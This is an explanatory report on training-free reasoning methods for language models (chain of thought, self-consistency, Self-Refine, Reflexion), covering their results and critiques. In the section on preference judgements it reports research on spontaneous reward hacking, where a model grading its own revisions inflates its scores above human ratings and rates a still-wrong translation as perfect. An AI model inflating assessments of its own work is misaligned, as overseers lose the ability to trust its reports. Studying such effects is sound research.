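# Tree of Thoughts, Self-Refine, Reflexion and other training-free reasoning methods for language models

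## Sampling and step-by-step prompting before 2023

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It usually answers a question in a single pass, which can go wrong on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Training-free reasoning methods aim to get better answers from the same model by calling it several times with different prompts. A method might collect several solutions and compare them, have the model criticise and rewrite a draft, or search over partial solutions and discard the unpromising ones. The best-known examples, Self-Refine, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, all appeared in 2023. Each is a scaffold, a fixed program of prompts and rules that makes these calls and produces one answer. They grew out of a few simpler techniques from the preceding years, which still serve as the baselines for judging them.

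### How a language model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and they determine how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens before it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion of them. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product of these single steps:

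$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The prompt is the text a user supplies at the start. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, including both prompt and output, that the model can process at once (2,048 for GPT-3). A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples of the task. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 examples into the context window. The examples affect the model's output only in that call and do not change its weights. Fine-tuning, the usual approach at the time, instead adjusts the weights using thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

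Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Near zero, the software picks the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), and repeated calls give much the same text. Any method that compares several attempts needs a temperature well above zero so that the attempts differ.

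A language model adds each new token to the input for the next one and never goes back to delete any. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that such models have "no mechanism to correct their own errors". The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, shows how early an error can ruin an attempt. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solver who starts with 4 + 9 is left with 13, 10 and 13, which cannot make 24. When Yao, Yu and colleagues gave such puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), about 60% of its step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step, roughly the first three words. A model can recover only by writing more text that withdraws the bad step and starts again, a habit that developers later trained into reasoning models.

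### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced such chains by changing only the few-shot examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the total, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, it answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

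With eight examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model (540 billion weights) rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. The benefit depended on model size. Among the models of 2022, chains of thought lowered accuracy for most of those under 10 billion weights, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

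The gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from the content of the steps, which had to precede the answer so that the answer could depend on them. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 14.3% with a chain of thought. To check whether extra computation alone would help, since every extra token means another pass through the network, they had the model print a row of dots before the answer, and it scored 6.4%. Moving the reasoning to after the answer gave 6.1%. Later work made the examples optional. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts, the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought.

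A chain of thought is still a single text generated from left to right, and one mistake can make its answer wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. Such errors look partly accidental, so a second attempt might avoid them.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency takes several attempts and lets them vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the chain-of-thought prompt, sampled 40 chains at a moderate temperature, read off the final answer $a_i$ from each chain and returned the most common one:

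$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \#\{\,i : a_i=a\,\}$$

Self-consistency counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In one example from the self-consistency paper, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy answer was 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains used different calculations (60 - 20 - 15, and 45 - 20) and both gave 25.

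On GSM8K, majority voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first 5 or 10 chains. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy tracked the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer, so a split vote is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own solution did not help (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. This was an early hint that a model that can produce a right answer may have little ability to recognise it, a problem that recurs throughout work on training-free reasoning.

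Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays or programs will almost never be identical, so counting them is useless without another test of agreement.

### When a majority vote helps

The arithmetic of voting is easiest to see with a question that has two possible answers. Suppose that the samples are independent and that each is right with probability $p$. A majority of three is right when all three samples are right or exactly two are:

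$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If each sample is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that a majority of three samples is right is 0.648 at $p=0.6$. At $p=0.4$ it is 0.352, worse than a single sample. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $k$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

| Chance that one sample is right | Samples | Majority is right | At least one is right |
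|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 3 | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 60% | 5 | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 3 | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 40% | 5 | 31.7% | 92.2% |

Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. If a model is right 40% of the time, five samples will include a correct answer 92% of the time, but the vote will reject it in most of those cases.

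A real test mixes easy and hard questions, so its overall score can rise and then fall as more votes are added. Suppose the chance that one sample is correct is $p=0.9$ on half the questions and $p=0.45$ on the other half. One sample scores 67.5% on average and a vote of three scores 69.9%, but with a very large number of votes the score falls towards 50%, because the vote gets the hard questions wrong. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in practice and attributed it to the same mix of easy and hard questions.

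Voting is more forgiving on most mathematics problems than in the two-answer case, because wrong answers can be split among many values. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer gets the most votes in the long run. Self-consistency works as well as it does on word problems because mistakes tend to lead to different answers. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, and more samples do not fix this. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, even a vote weighted by exact quality scores can in the worst case stay a fixed distance short of the best result, however many samples it counts.

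### Having a right answer and picking it

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one sample, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, OpenAI's family of programming models, on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem had a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected output.

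Drawing exactly $k$ samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they drew $n=200$, counted the number $c$ that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is just under 95%. The guide prints 0.94, which is the value given by the shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$, an estimate that Chen and colleagues showed to be biased. The best temperature also depends on $k$. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, since pass@k rewards variety and doesn't penalize bad samples.

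Pass@k doesn't measure whether a method can identify the correct sample. That requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model, or the original model prompted for a verdict. Best-of-N samples $N$ answers and uses a verifier to pick one. An oracle label is the correct answer itself, used during an experiment to tell the method whether to stop or try again. Someone with a real question has no oracle label. Pass@k is equivalent to best-of-N with an oracle as the verifier, so it is the upper limit for any method that only selects among the same samples.

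Chen and colleagues' results for Codex-S, their strongest version, show how far a weaker judge falls below that ceiling. One sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Generating 100 samples and picking one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%, while picking the one with the model's highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Selecting by the model's own confidence therefore gained about 7 percentage points over a single sample, compared with about 40 for selecting by the tests. The 77.5% is also an oracle figure, because the same tests were used to choose the sample and to grade it.

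A trained verifier is better at choosing among samples. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write solutions and another to predict whether a solution was correct, then returned the highest-scoring of 100 samples. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

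That verifier falls outside this report's scope because it has to be trained. "Training-free" excludes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely) and reward models, which are trained to score answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between tuning-based and inference-based methods in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*. The term "training-free" describes only what a method adds, since the underlying model has already been trained.

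Drawing more samples does not close the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on competition-style mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of their best selection method rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods tested included majority voting and reward models. Some of the 98.44% is presumably luck, since 10,000 attempts will produce a few correct answers through bad reasoning, but a gap of 57 points is hard to attribute to lucky guesses alone. When a test suite could be used to select answers, extra samples directly increased the share of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, another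 open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

### Counting the cost

All of these methods use extra computation to improve accuracy, so a fair comparison has to include how much each one uses. The simplest unit is the call, one request to the model, but one call may return a single word and another several pages. Tokens are a better measure, with input and output counted separately where their prices differ. Self-consistency with 40 chains generates about 40 times the output of one chain, though the software can process the shared prompt once. If a scaffold feeds earlier drafts back into each new prompt, those drafts count as input again every round, so its token use grows faster than its number of calls.

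Prices per token also differ between models, so several attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one by an expensive model. In their repeated-sampling study, Brown and colleagues gave the cheap model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each software bug. It fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. On the same bugs, single attempts by GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The 29.6% figure counts a bug as fixed if any of the five attempts passed the tests, so only someone who has those tests to run can get the saving.

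## How Self-Refine drafts, critiques and revises

Self-Refine rewrites a single answer, whereas voting and best-of-N choose among several finished ones. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model write a draft, criticise it and then revise it. They tested the method on three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, its chat version ChatGPT, and GPT-4.

Self-Refine depends on a model's ability to find faults in a draft that it failed to avoid while writing. People can often do this when they reread their work. The self-consistency experiments had already given some reason to doubt that language models can, because PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

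### The loop

Self-Refine uses three prompts, one for drafting, one for feedback and one for revision. Each contains a few worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt, for instance, consist of a task, a draft and a criticism of that draft. Write $x$ for the task, $M$ for the model and $\|$ for joining texts end to end. The first draft is

$$y_0=M(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,x)$$

The model then reads its latest draft $y_t$ and writes feedback $f_t$:

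$$f_t=M(p_{\text{fb}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_t)$$

Finally it writes a new draft from a prompt that contains every earlier draft with its feedback:

$$y_{t+1}=M(p_{\text{refine}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_0\,\|\,f_0\,\|\cdots\|\,y_t\,\|\,f_t)$$

After each piece of feedback, the program checks a stopping rule, which differs by task. It may stop when the feedback contains a high enough score or a statement that nothing needs fixing, or after a set number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

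Self-Refine gives the example of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft is correct but slow, because it uses a loop to add each number in turn. The feedback is that the loop is a brute-force approach and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better. The revised program is a single line that applies the formula. For N = 1,000,000, the loop performs about a million additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division.

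Most of the reasoning in this example is in the feedback, which identifies the slow part and supplies the replacement. Madaan and colleagues wrote their example criticisms to be both specific, meaning that they point to a particular part of the draft, and actionable, meaning that they propose a concrete change.

Four full rounds take nine calls, one for the first draft and two for each round. The four revision prompts contain ten pairs of draft and feedback in total. For the same money, one could generate several independent samples, but human readers preferred Self-Refine's output to four initial samples from ChatGPT.

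In a conference presentation, Madaan and colleagues said that Self-Refine keeps the whole history because earlier drafts show the model what not to generate. Later evidence on this is mixed. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count, while a program reported every remaining violation. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word. In a set of such runs by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, deleting the history made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 and 49 percentage points respectively. These models seem to have been copying the old drafts. However, the share of runs that eventually met every requirement rose by only 11 points for Llama and 5 for GLM. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

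### Results on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues chose seven tasks, four of which have no standard automatic score. These are GPT-4's results:

| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a reply in a conversation | Preference between the two versions | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment | Preference between the two versions | 3.8 | 36.2 |
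| Inventing an acronym for a title | Preference between the two versions | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code more readable | Variables that GPT-4 judged well named | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs successfully sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving GSM8K word problems | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

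Averaged over all three models and seven tasks, the gain is just under 19 points, but that average combines preference rates with individual scores, which aren't comparable. In the dialogue task, judges preferred the revised reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the first reply in 25.4%. If revision had made no difference, both figures would be about 50%. The two sentiment figures add up to only 40%, presumably because most of the other comparisons had no clear winner. In the last three rows, each version gets its own score, so a rise from 27.3 to 36.0 means that more programs ran faster.

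GPT-4 gained more than the other two models on most tasks. Madaan and colleagues also tried Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open model, which could not run the loop reliably. It had trouble writing feedback in the required format, and even when it received good feedback, it often repeated its draft or generated an invented conversation.

### Why mathematics barely improved

On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised the scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT by 0.2 points each and did not improve GPT-3.5's. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to feedback that missed errors. A wrong solution may differ from a right one by a single operation and otherwise read well, and for 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good".

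ChatGPT's first drafts were right 74.8% of the time. If it approved 94% of them, it approved at least about three quarters of its wrong answers, or 19% of all answers. Revising the other 6% could then have raised accuracy by at most 6 points.

The gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. This signal sends the model back to mistakes it would have approved and keeps it from revising correct answers into wrong ones. The model could fix some of its wrong solutions once it knew which they were, which shows that it had trouble detecting its errors. However, the signal amounts to an oracle label, so the experiment does not offer a practical way to raise scores.

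Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in 70 cases of code optimisation and mathematics that they reviewed, half of them successes and half failures. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% came from a faulty revision based on good feedback. Developers have since responded to this weakness, and according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new refinement system bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running a program or consulting a solver.

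### What the feedback and extra rounds add

To test whether the feedback mattered, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with generic comments, such as a request to make the code more efficient, or removed it and just asked for a revision. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller for code optimization and acronym generation. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none, compared with 23.9% for its first drafts. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0, in the same order.

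These ablations support having a feedback step, but the evidence that detailed criticism helps comes mainly from sentiment reversal. With acronyms, a vague request to improve worked nearly as well as detailed criticism. A model asked for a better acronym will produce another candidate regardless of the criticism, so some of the benefit may come just from having a second try.

The scores by round, averaged over the three models, show how quickly the returns fall:

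| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing with given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The first round produced 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained in code optimisation. Writing with given words kept improving for longer, perhaps because each round picks up a few words that the previous draft missed. Later drafts are not always better, though. For example, an acronym can become easier to pronounce but lose its connection to the title. For tasks like this, Madaan and colleagues had the model score each draft on several qualities and used the scores to choose which draft to return, so both the criticism and the final selection depend on the model's own judgement.

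### What preference judgements can show

People compared a subset of the outputs without knowing which version was which. In the sentiment task, they preferred the revised review in 75% of comparisons and the first version in 21%. For dialogue, the split was 48% to 20%, with no preference in the remaining third. Excluding ties, the revised reply won about 71% of the time, close to the 74.6% in GPT-4's results. For acronyms, the split was 45% to 12%, with no preference in 43% of comparisons.

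Madaan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges and reported a correlation with human preferences of 82% on sentiment reversal, 71% on dialogue and 68% on acronyms. That is good enough to detect a large effect, but model judges may still have tastes that people do not share, and in the GPT-4 experiments the judge was also the writer. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) recounts earlier findings that model judges tend to favour long answers and their own answers. Self-preference cannot explain all of Self-Refine's results, because GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT also gained on these tasks, and the same model wrote both the first and revised versions. Length is harder to rule out. In one of the Self-Refine paper's examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The first reply is a brief remark about socialising and staying active, while the revised one is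 longer and more engaging, describing the sport and asking whether the user has played before.

Model judges have improved since, though unevenly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, has almost disappeared from the newest judges. Wordiness still biased all five judges it tested.

A model that judges its own work inside the loop is less reliable than one that compares outputs afterwards. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as author and judge. Human annotators scored every version using the same written criteria. When GPT-3.5 played both roles and saw the same history in each, its scores rose well above the human ones, and the human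 scores fell in the last round. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the loop itself. Human and model scores both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. The effect was milder in GPT-4, and the annotators rated its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

Pan and colleagues' finding casts doubt on the scores that Self-Refine uses inside its loop to decide when to stop and which draft to keep. It does not invalidate Madaan and colleagues' preference results, which come from comparisons made outside the loop.

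Xu and colleagues give an example of how far those internal scores can drift. They asked GPT-4 to translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 instead wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this translation -11, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to -25 (worst). After two revisions, GPT-4 had described the rats as "non-diabetic" before they fell ill and changed "he added" to "he elaborated". It now gave the translation a perfect score, while the human rater still gave it -11. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that the loop makes text more fluent and easier to understand but doesn't necessarily make the improvement requested in the prompt. Readers comparing two texts may well prefer the more fluent one. Their preferences are therefore reasonable evidence about tone and style, where the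 reader's reaction is much of what matters, but weak evidence about accuracy.

### Why visible requirements suit revision

The task with 20 to 30 given words can be judged without relying on taste, because the model only has to check the draft for each word listed in the prompt. Finding a missing word doesn't require redoing any reasoning, as finding an error in a mathematics solution would, and adding the word usually leaves the others in place.

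The jump from 15 to 45 is also partly due to how the task is scored. According to Xu and colleagues, who reused the measure, a text gets 1 if it contains every required word and 0 otherwise. Suppose a text needs 30 words and each appears independently with the same probability. Then 15% of texts will be complete if the average text lacks 1.8 words, and 45% if it lacks 0.8. On these assumptions, the score triples when texts include about one more required word on average, which is a real improvement but a less dramatic one than the jump in score would imply.

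Xu and colleagues ran a similar loop on 100 of these problems with their own prompts. GPT-4's first drafts were complete about 40% of the time, compared with 15% in the original experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, produced complete first drafts about 2% of the time, compared with 44% for ChatGPT in the original. These differences suggest that first-draft scores depend heavily on the details of the set-up. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose to 20% by the fifth round and then levelled off, as did GPT-4's. Both models overestimated their progress. GPT-4 struggled to spot the last few missing words, though a draft with many gaps is easy to criticise.

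A later paper, *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), separates knowing the requirements from checking them. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A response passes only if it meets all of them. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers without seeing the checklist, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns. The rate reached 75.8% when the model saw the checklist after its first answer but wasn't told which items it had failed, and 94.7% when it was told. Most of the improvement came from learning the criteria, after which the model could do much, but not all, of the checking itself.

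If Self-Refine's feedback prompt contains criteria that the drafting prompt left out, the revision has an advantage unrelated to criticism, because the model might have met those criteria in its first draft had it known them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, argue that a test of self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information, and they fault Self-Refine for using weak prompts for its first drafts. The objection applies to constrained generation, where researchers later wrote a better first prompt and found that revision no longer helped. Kamoi and colleagues accept that self-correction can work when an answer breaks into parts that the model can check separately, such as the items in a list.

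Revision can still help a lot when the first prompt is complete, if the check is reliable. Jiang and colleagues stated all the requirements at the start, including words that had to appear in a text, stand at certain positions or end certain sentences. A program then gave the models feedback that correctly listed every violation. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 71.9% of its first drafts and 99.8% after up to eight revisions, and Claude Opus 5 went from 52.9% to 98.8%. But the small model Qwen3 1.7B only went from 22.7% to 24.2%.

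## How Reflexion learns from failed attempts

When an attempt fails, Reflexion has the model write a short note on what went wrong and start the task over with the note in the prompt, rather than edit its earlier draft as in Self-Refine. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) introduced the method in March 2023 and designed it for agents, which are language models that a program connects to an environment, such as a game or a search engine, so that some of the text they write is carried out as commands. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) expanded the paper later that year with experiments on programming, and released their code and the logs of their runs.

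### The loop over trials

The actor is the part of the scaffold that attempts the task. On interactive tasks, it uses the prompting method from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model alternates between writing its reasoning and issuing a command. After each command, the environment returns an observation, such as the contents of a drawer, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt.

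An evaluator then judges the attempt. It can be a hand-written rule, a set of unit tests or an answer key, and it only has to return success or failure. After a failure, the program calls the model again for the self-reflection step. The prompt contains the task, a record of the failed attempt, the verdict and any earlier lessons. It also contains two examples, each pairing a failed attempt with a good reflection, and an instruction to write a new plan that names the specific actions the agent should have taken.

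With $M$ again standing for the model, write $\tau_k$ for the record of trial $k$, $r_k$ for the verdict (0 or 1) and $m_k$ for the memory. The new lesson is

$$\ell_k=M(p_{\text{reflect}}\,\|\,\tau_k\,\|\,r_k\,\|\,m_k)$$

The program adds $\ell_k$ to the memory, resets the environment and runs the actor again with the memory in its prompt. The memory holds one to three lessons, depending on the task, because the prompt has to fit into the context window. The loop ends when an attempt succeeds, the trials run out or further trials stop improving the results.

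### Reinforcement learning without a gradient

Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights $\theta$ after the agent receives a reward. In the simplest version, an algorithm moves them by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$ most steeply:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_k)$$

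Reflexion also has repeated trials and a reward, and the agent behaves differently from one trial to the next. Only the text in $m_k$ changes, while $\theta$ stays fixed. Text has no gradient, so the program cannot compute which lesson would raise the chance of success. With an exact gradient and a small enough step, the expected reward rises until the gradient reaches zero. A new lesson has no such guarantee, and a bad one can make the next trial worse.

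A score of 0 on an attempt with 30 actions does not show which action caused the failure. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts to work that out statistically, while a model writing a reflection can identify the action after one failure, provided it finds the right one. In these experiments, each lesson helps only with the task that produced it, because the agent starts each new task with an empty memory. Some later methods share lessons across tasks.

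### The mug and the desk lamp

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent moves around simulated homes and handles objects by typing commands. In an example from the Reflexion paper, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a bedroom. In the first trial, it found both objects on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then wrote that it still needed to find a lamp and went to desk 2. Desk 2 had no lamp, yet the agent wrote that it had found the lamp and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened either time, and the agent failed the trial.

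The model wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. Without reflections, the agent needed six trials to solve the task.

That lesson was useful for the lamp's location, but its explanation of the failure was wrong. The first trial failed because the agent walked away from the lamp. The order of the two objects made no difference, and the agent again took the mug first in the successful trial.

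Most of the lesson's wording also came from the prompt. One of the prompt's two worked examples involves a bowl and a desk lamp in a room with the same list of furniture. Its reflection also recommends looking for the lamp first and places it on desk 1. The model's lesson is almost a copy, with a mug in place of the bowl. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2024 critique of ReAct, came to a similar conclusion about the actor. It attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to prompt examples that closely resemble the task rather than to the mixing of reasoning with actions. The mug example is therefore weak evidence that a model can diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

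### Household tasks with a hand-written rule

The experiments differ most in where the verdict came from:

| Task | Source of the verdict | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | Hand-written rule for failure, game's own signal for success | 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | Answer key | 34% | 54% |
| WebShop, 100 purchases | Success signal from the simulated shop | 34% | 35% |
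| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | Tests written by the model | 60% | 68% |

In the first three rows, a task counts as solved if any trial succeeded, so the scores resemble pass@k more than pass@1. The agent without reflection could also retry in those rows. The programming rows compare Reflexion with a single attempt by GPT-4.

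In ALFWorld, the rule ended a trial if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. This rule can be applied without knowing the solution, but it cannot detect success, so the program also checked the game after every action to see whether the agent had reached its goal. A robot in a real kitchen would need another way to detect success.

The agent, which ran on GPT-3, solved about 84 of the 134 tasks (63%) on its first trial. With reflection, it had solved 130 after 12 trials. Retrying without reflection brought the total to only about 100, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

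Much of the benefit may have come from remembering where things were. An agent that knows the lamp is on desk 1 doesn't have to search six drawers again, which matters when it has only 30 actions. The remaining failures fit this explanation. With reflection, the agent eventually solved every task on which it had run out of actions, and the four it never solved all involved repeated actions.

### Questions graded against the answer key

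HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase within an article and submit an answer. The program compared each answer with the key and told the agent if it was wrong. Later critics objected to this use of oracle labels. Over seven trials, the agent with reflection went from 32% to 54% (the paper's abstract gives 51%). The agent without reflection stayed at 34%, and none of its retries produced a new correct answer. That is surprising, since repeated sampling usually produces at least a few, and it suggests that the retries were very similar.

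On some questions, learning that an answer is wrong is nearly the same as learning the right one. One question in the paper asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty, which didn't match the answer key. On the next trial, the agent wrote that both men had been in seven bands but concluded that Craig had been in more. The program marked this correct.

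A retry can also succeed when the reflection gives bad advice. Another question asks which role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor who starred in the film *Grown-Ups* is best known for. The agent first looked up Gorden Kaye, who was in the comedy but not the film, and gave his role. Its reflection recommended searching for Kaye, repeating its mistake. On the second attempt, the agent instead looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both, and answered correctly.

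Better evidence for the lessons comes from an ablation in which the agent was given the relevant passages instead of having to search for them. Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that saw only its previous attempt with one that also wrote a reflection on it. The reflection added 8 percentage points. Both agents knew that their last answer was wrong, so that knowledge alone can't explain the gain.

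Answers had to match the answer key exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation, so some right answers were rejected because they were worded differently. When Yao, Zhao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, they found that 29% were right answers that did not match the key. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the model's first answer was right in substance but was marked wrong, which led the model away from it on later trials. They repeated the experiment on the same 100 questions with GPT-3.5 and got a smaller gain, from 32% to 44% after five trials.

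### Programs judged by self-written tests

For programming, Shinn and colleagues replaced the answer key with a few unit tests, which the model wrote from the problem description before coding. The scaffold ran the model's program against these tests. If a test failed, the model received the error, reflected on it and rewrote the program. According to the paper, the benchmark's hidden tests graded only the final version.

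Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%, or about 18 more problems solved, on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to evaluate Codex. Ozer and colleagues got a similar improvement, from 81.7% to 89.4%, with only one retry per problem. They don't make clear whether they also used the hidden tests to decide which programs got a retry. If they did, their result relied on an oracle.

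On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the same procedure lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the quality of the self-written tests. Of the MBPP programs that passed their tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion submits a program as its final answer once it passes these tests, so it doesn't try to fix wrong programs that pass.

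That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it did worse than a single attempt. If the model's first program is wrong and passes a weak test, the result is the same as without Reflexion. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=\text{share of wrong programs fixed}-\text{share of right programs broken}$$

where both shares are fractions of all problems. Weak tests reduce the first term. For $\Delta$ to be negative, the loop has to break programs that were right, unless the two runs simply started from different samples. Programs can break when a self-written test is itself mistaken. The model might, for example, expect the wrong output for some input and then change a correct program to produce it. This was a real risk on MBPP, where 59% of the programs that failed their self-written tests were actually correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

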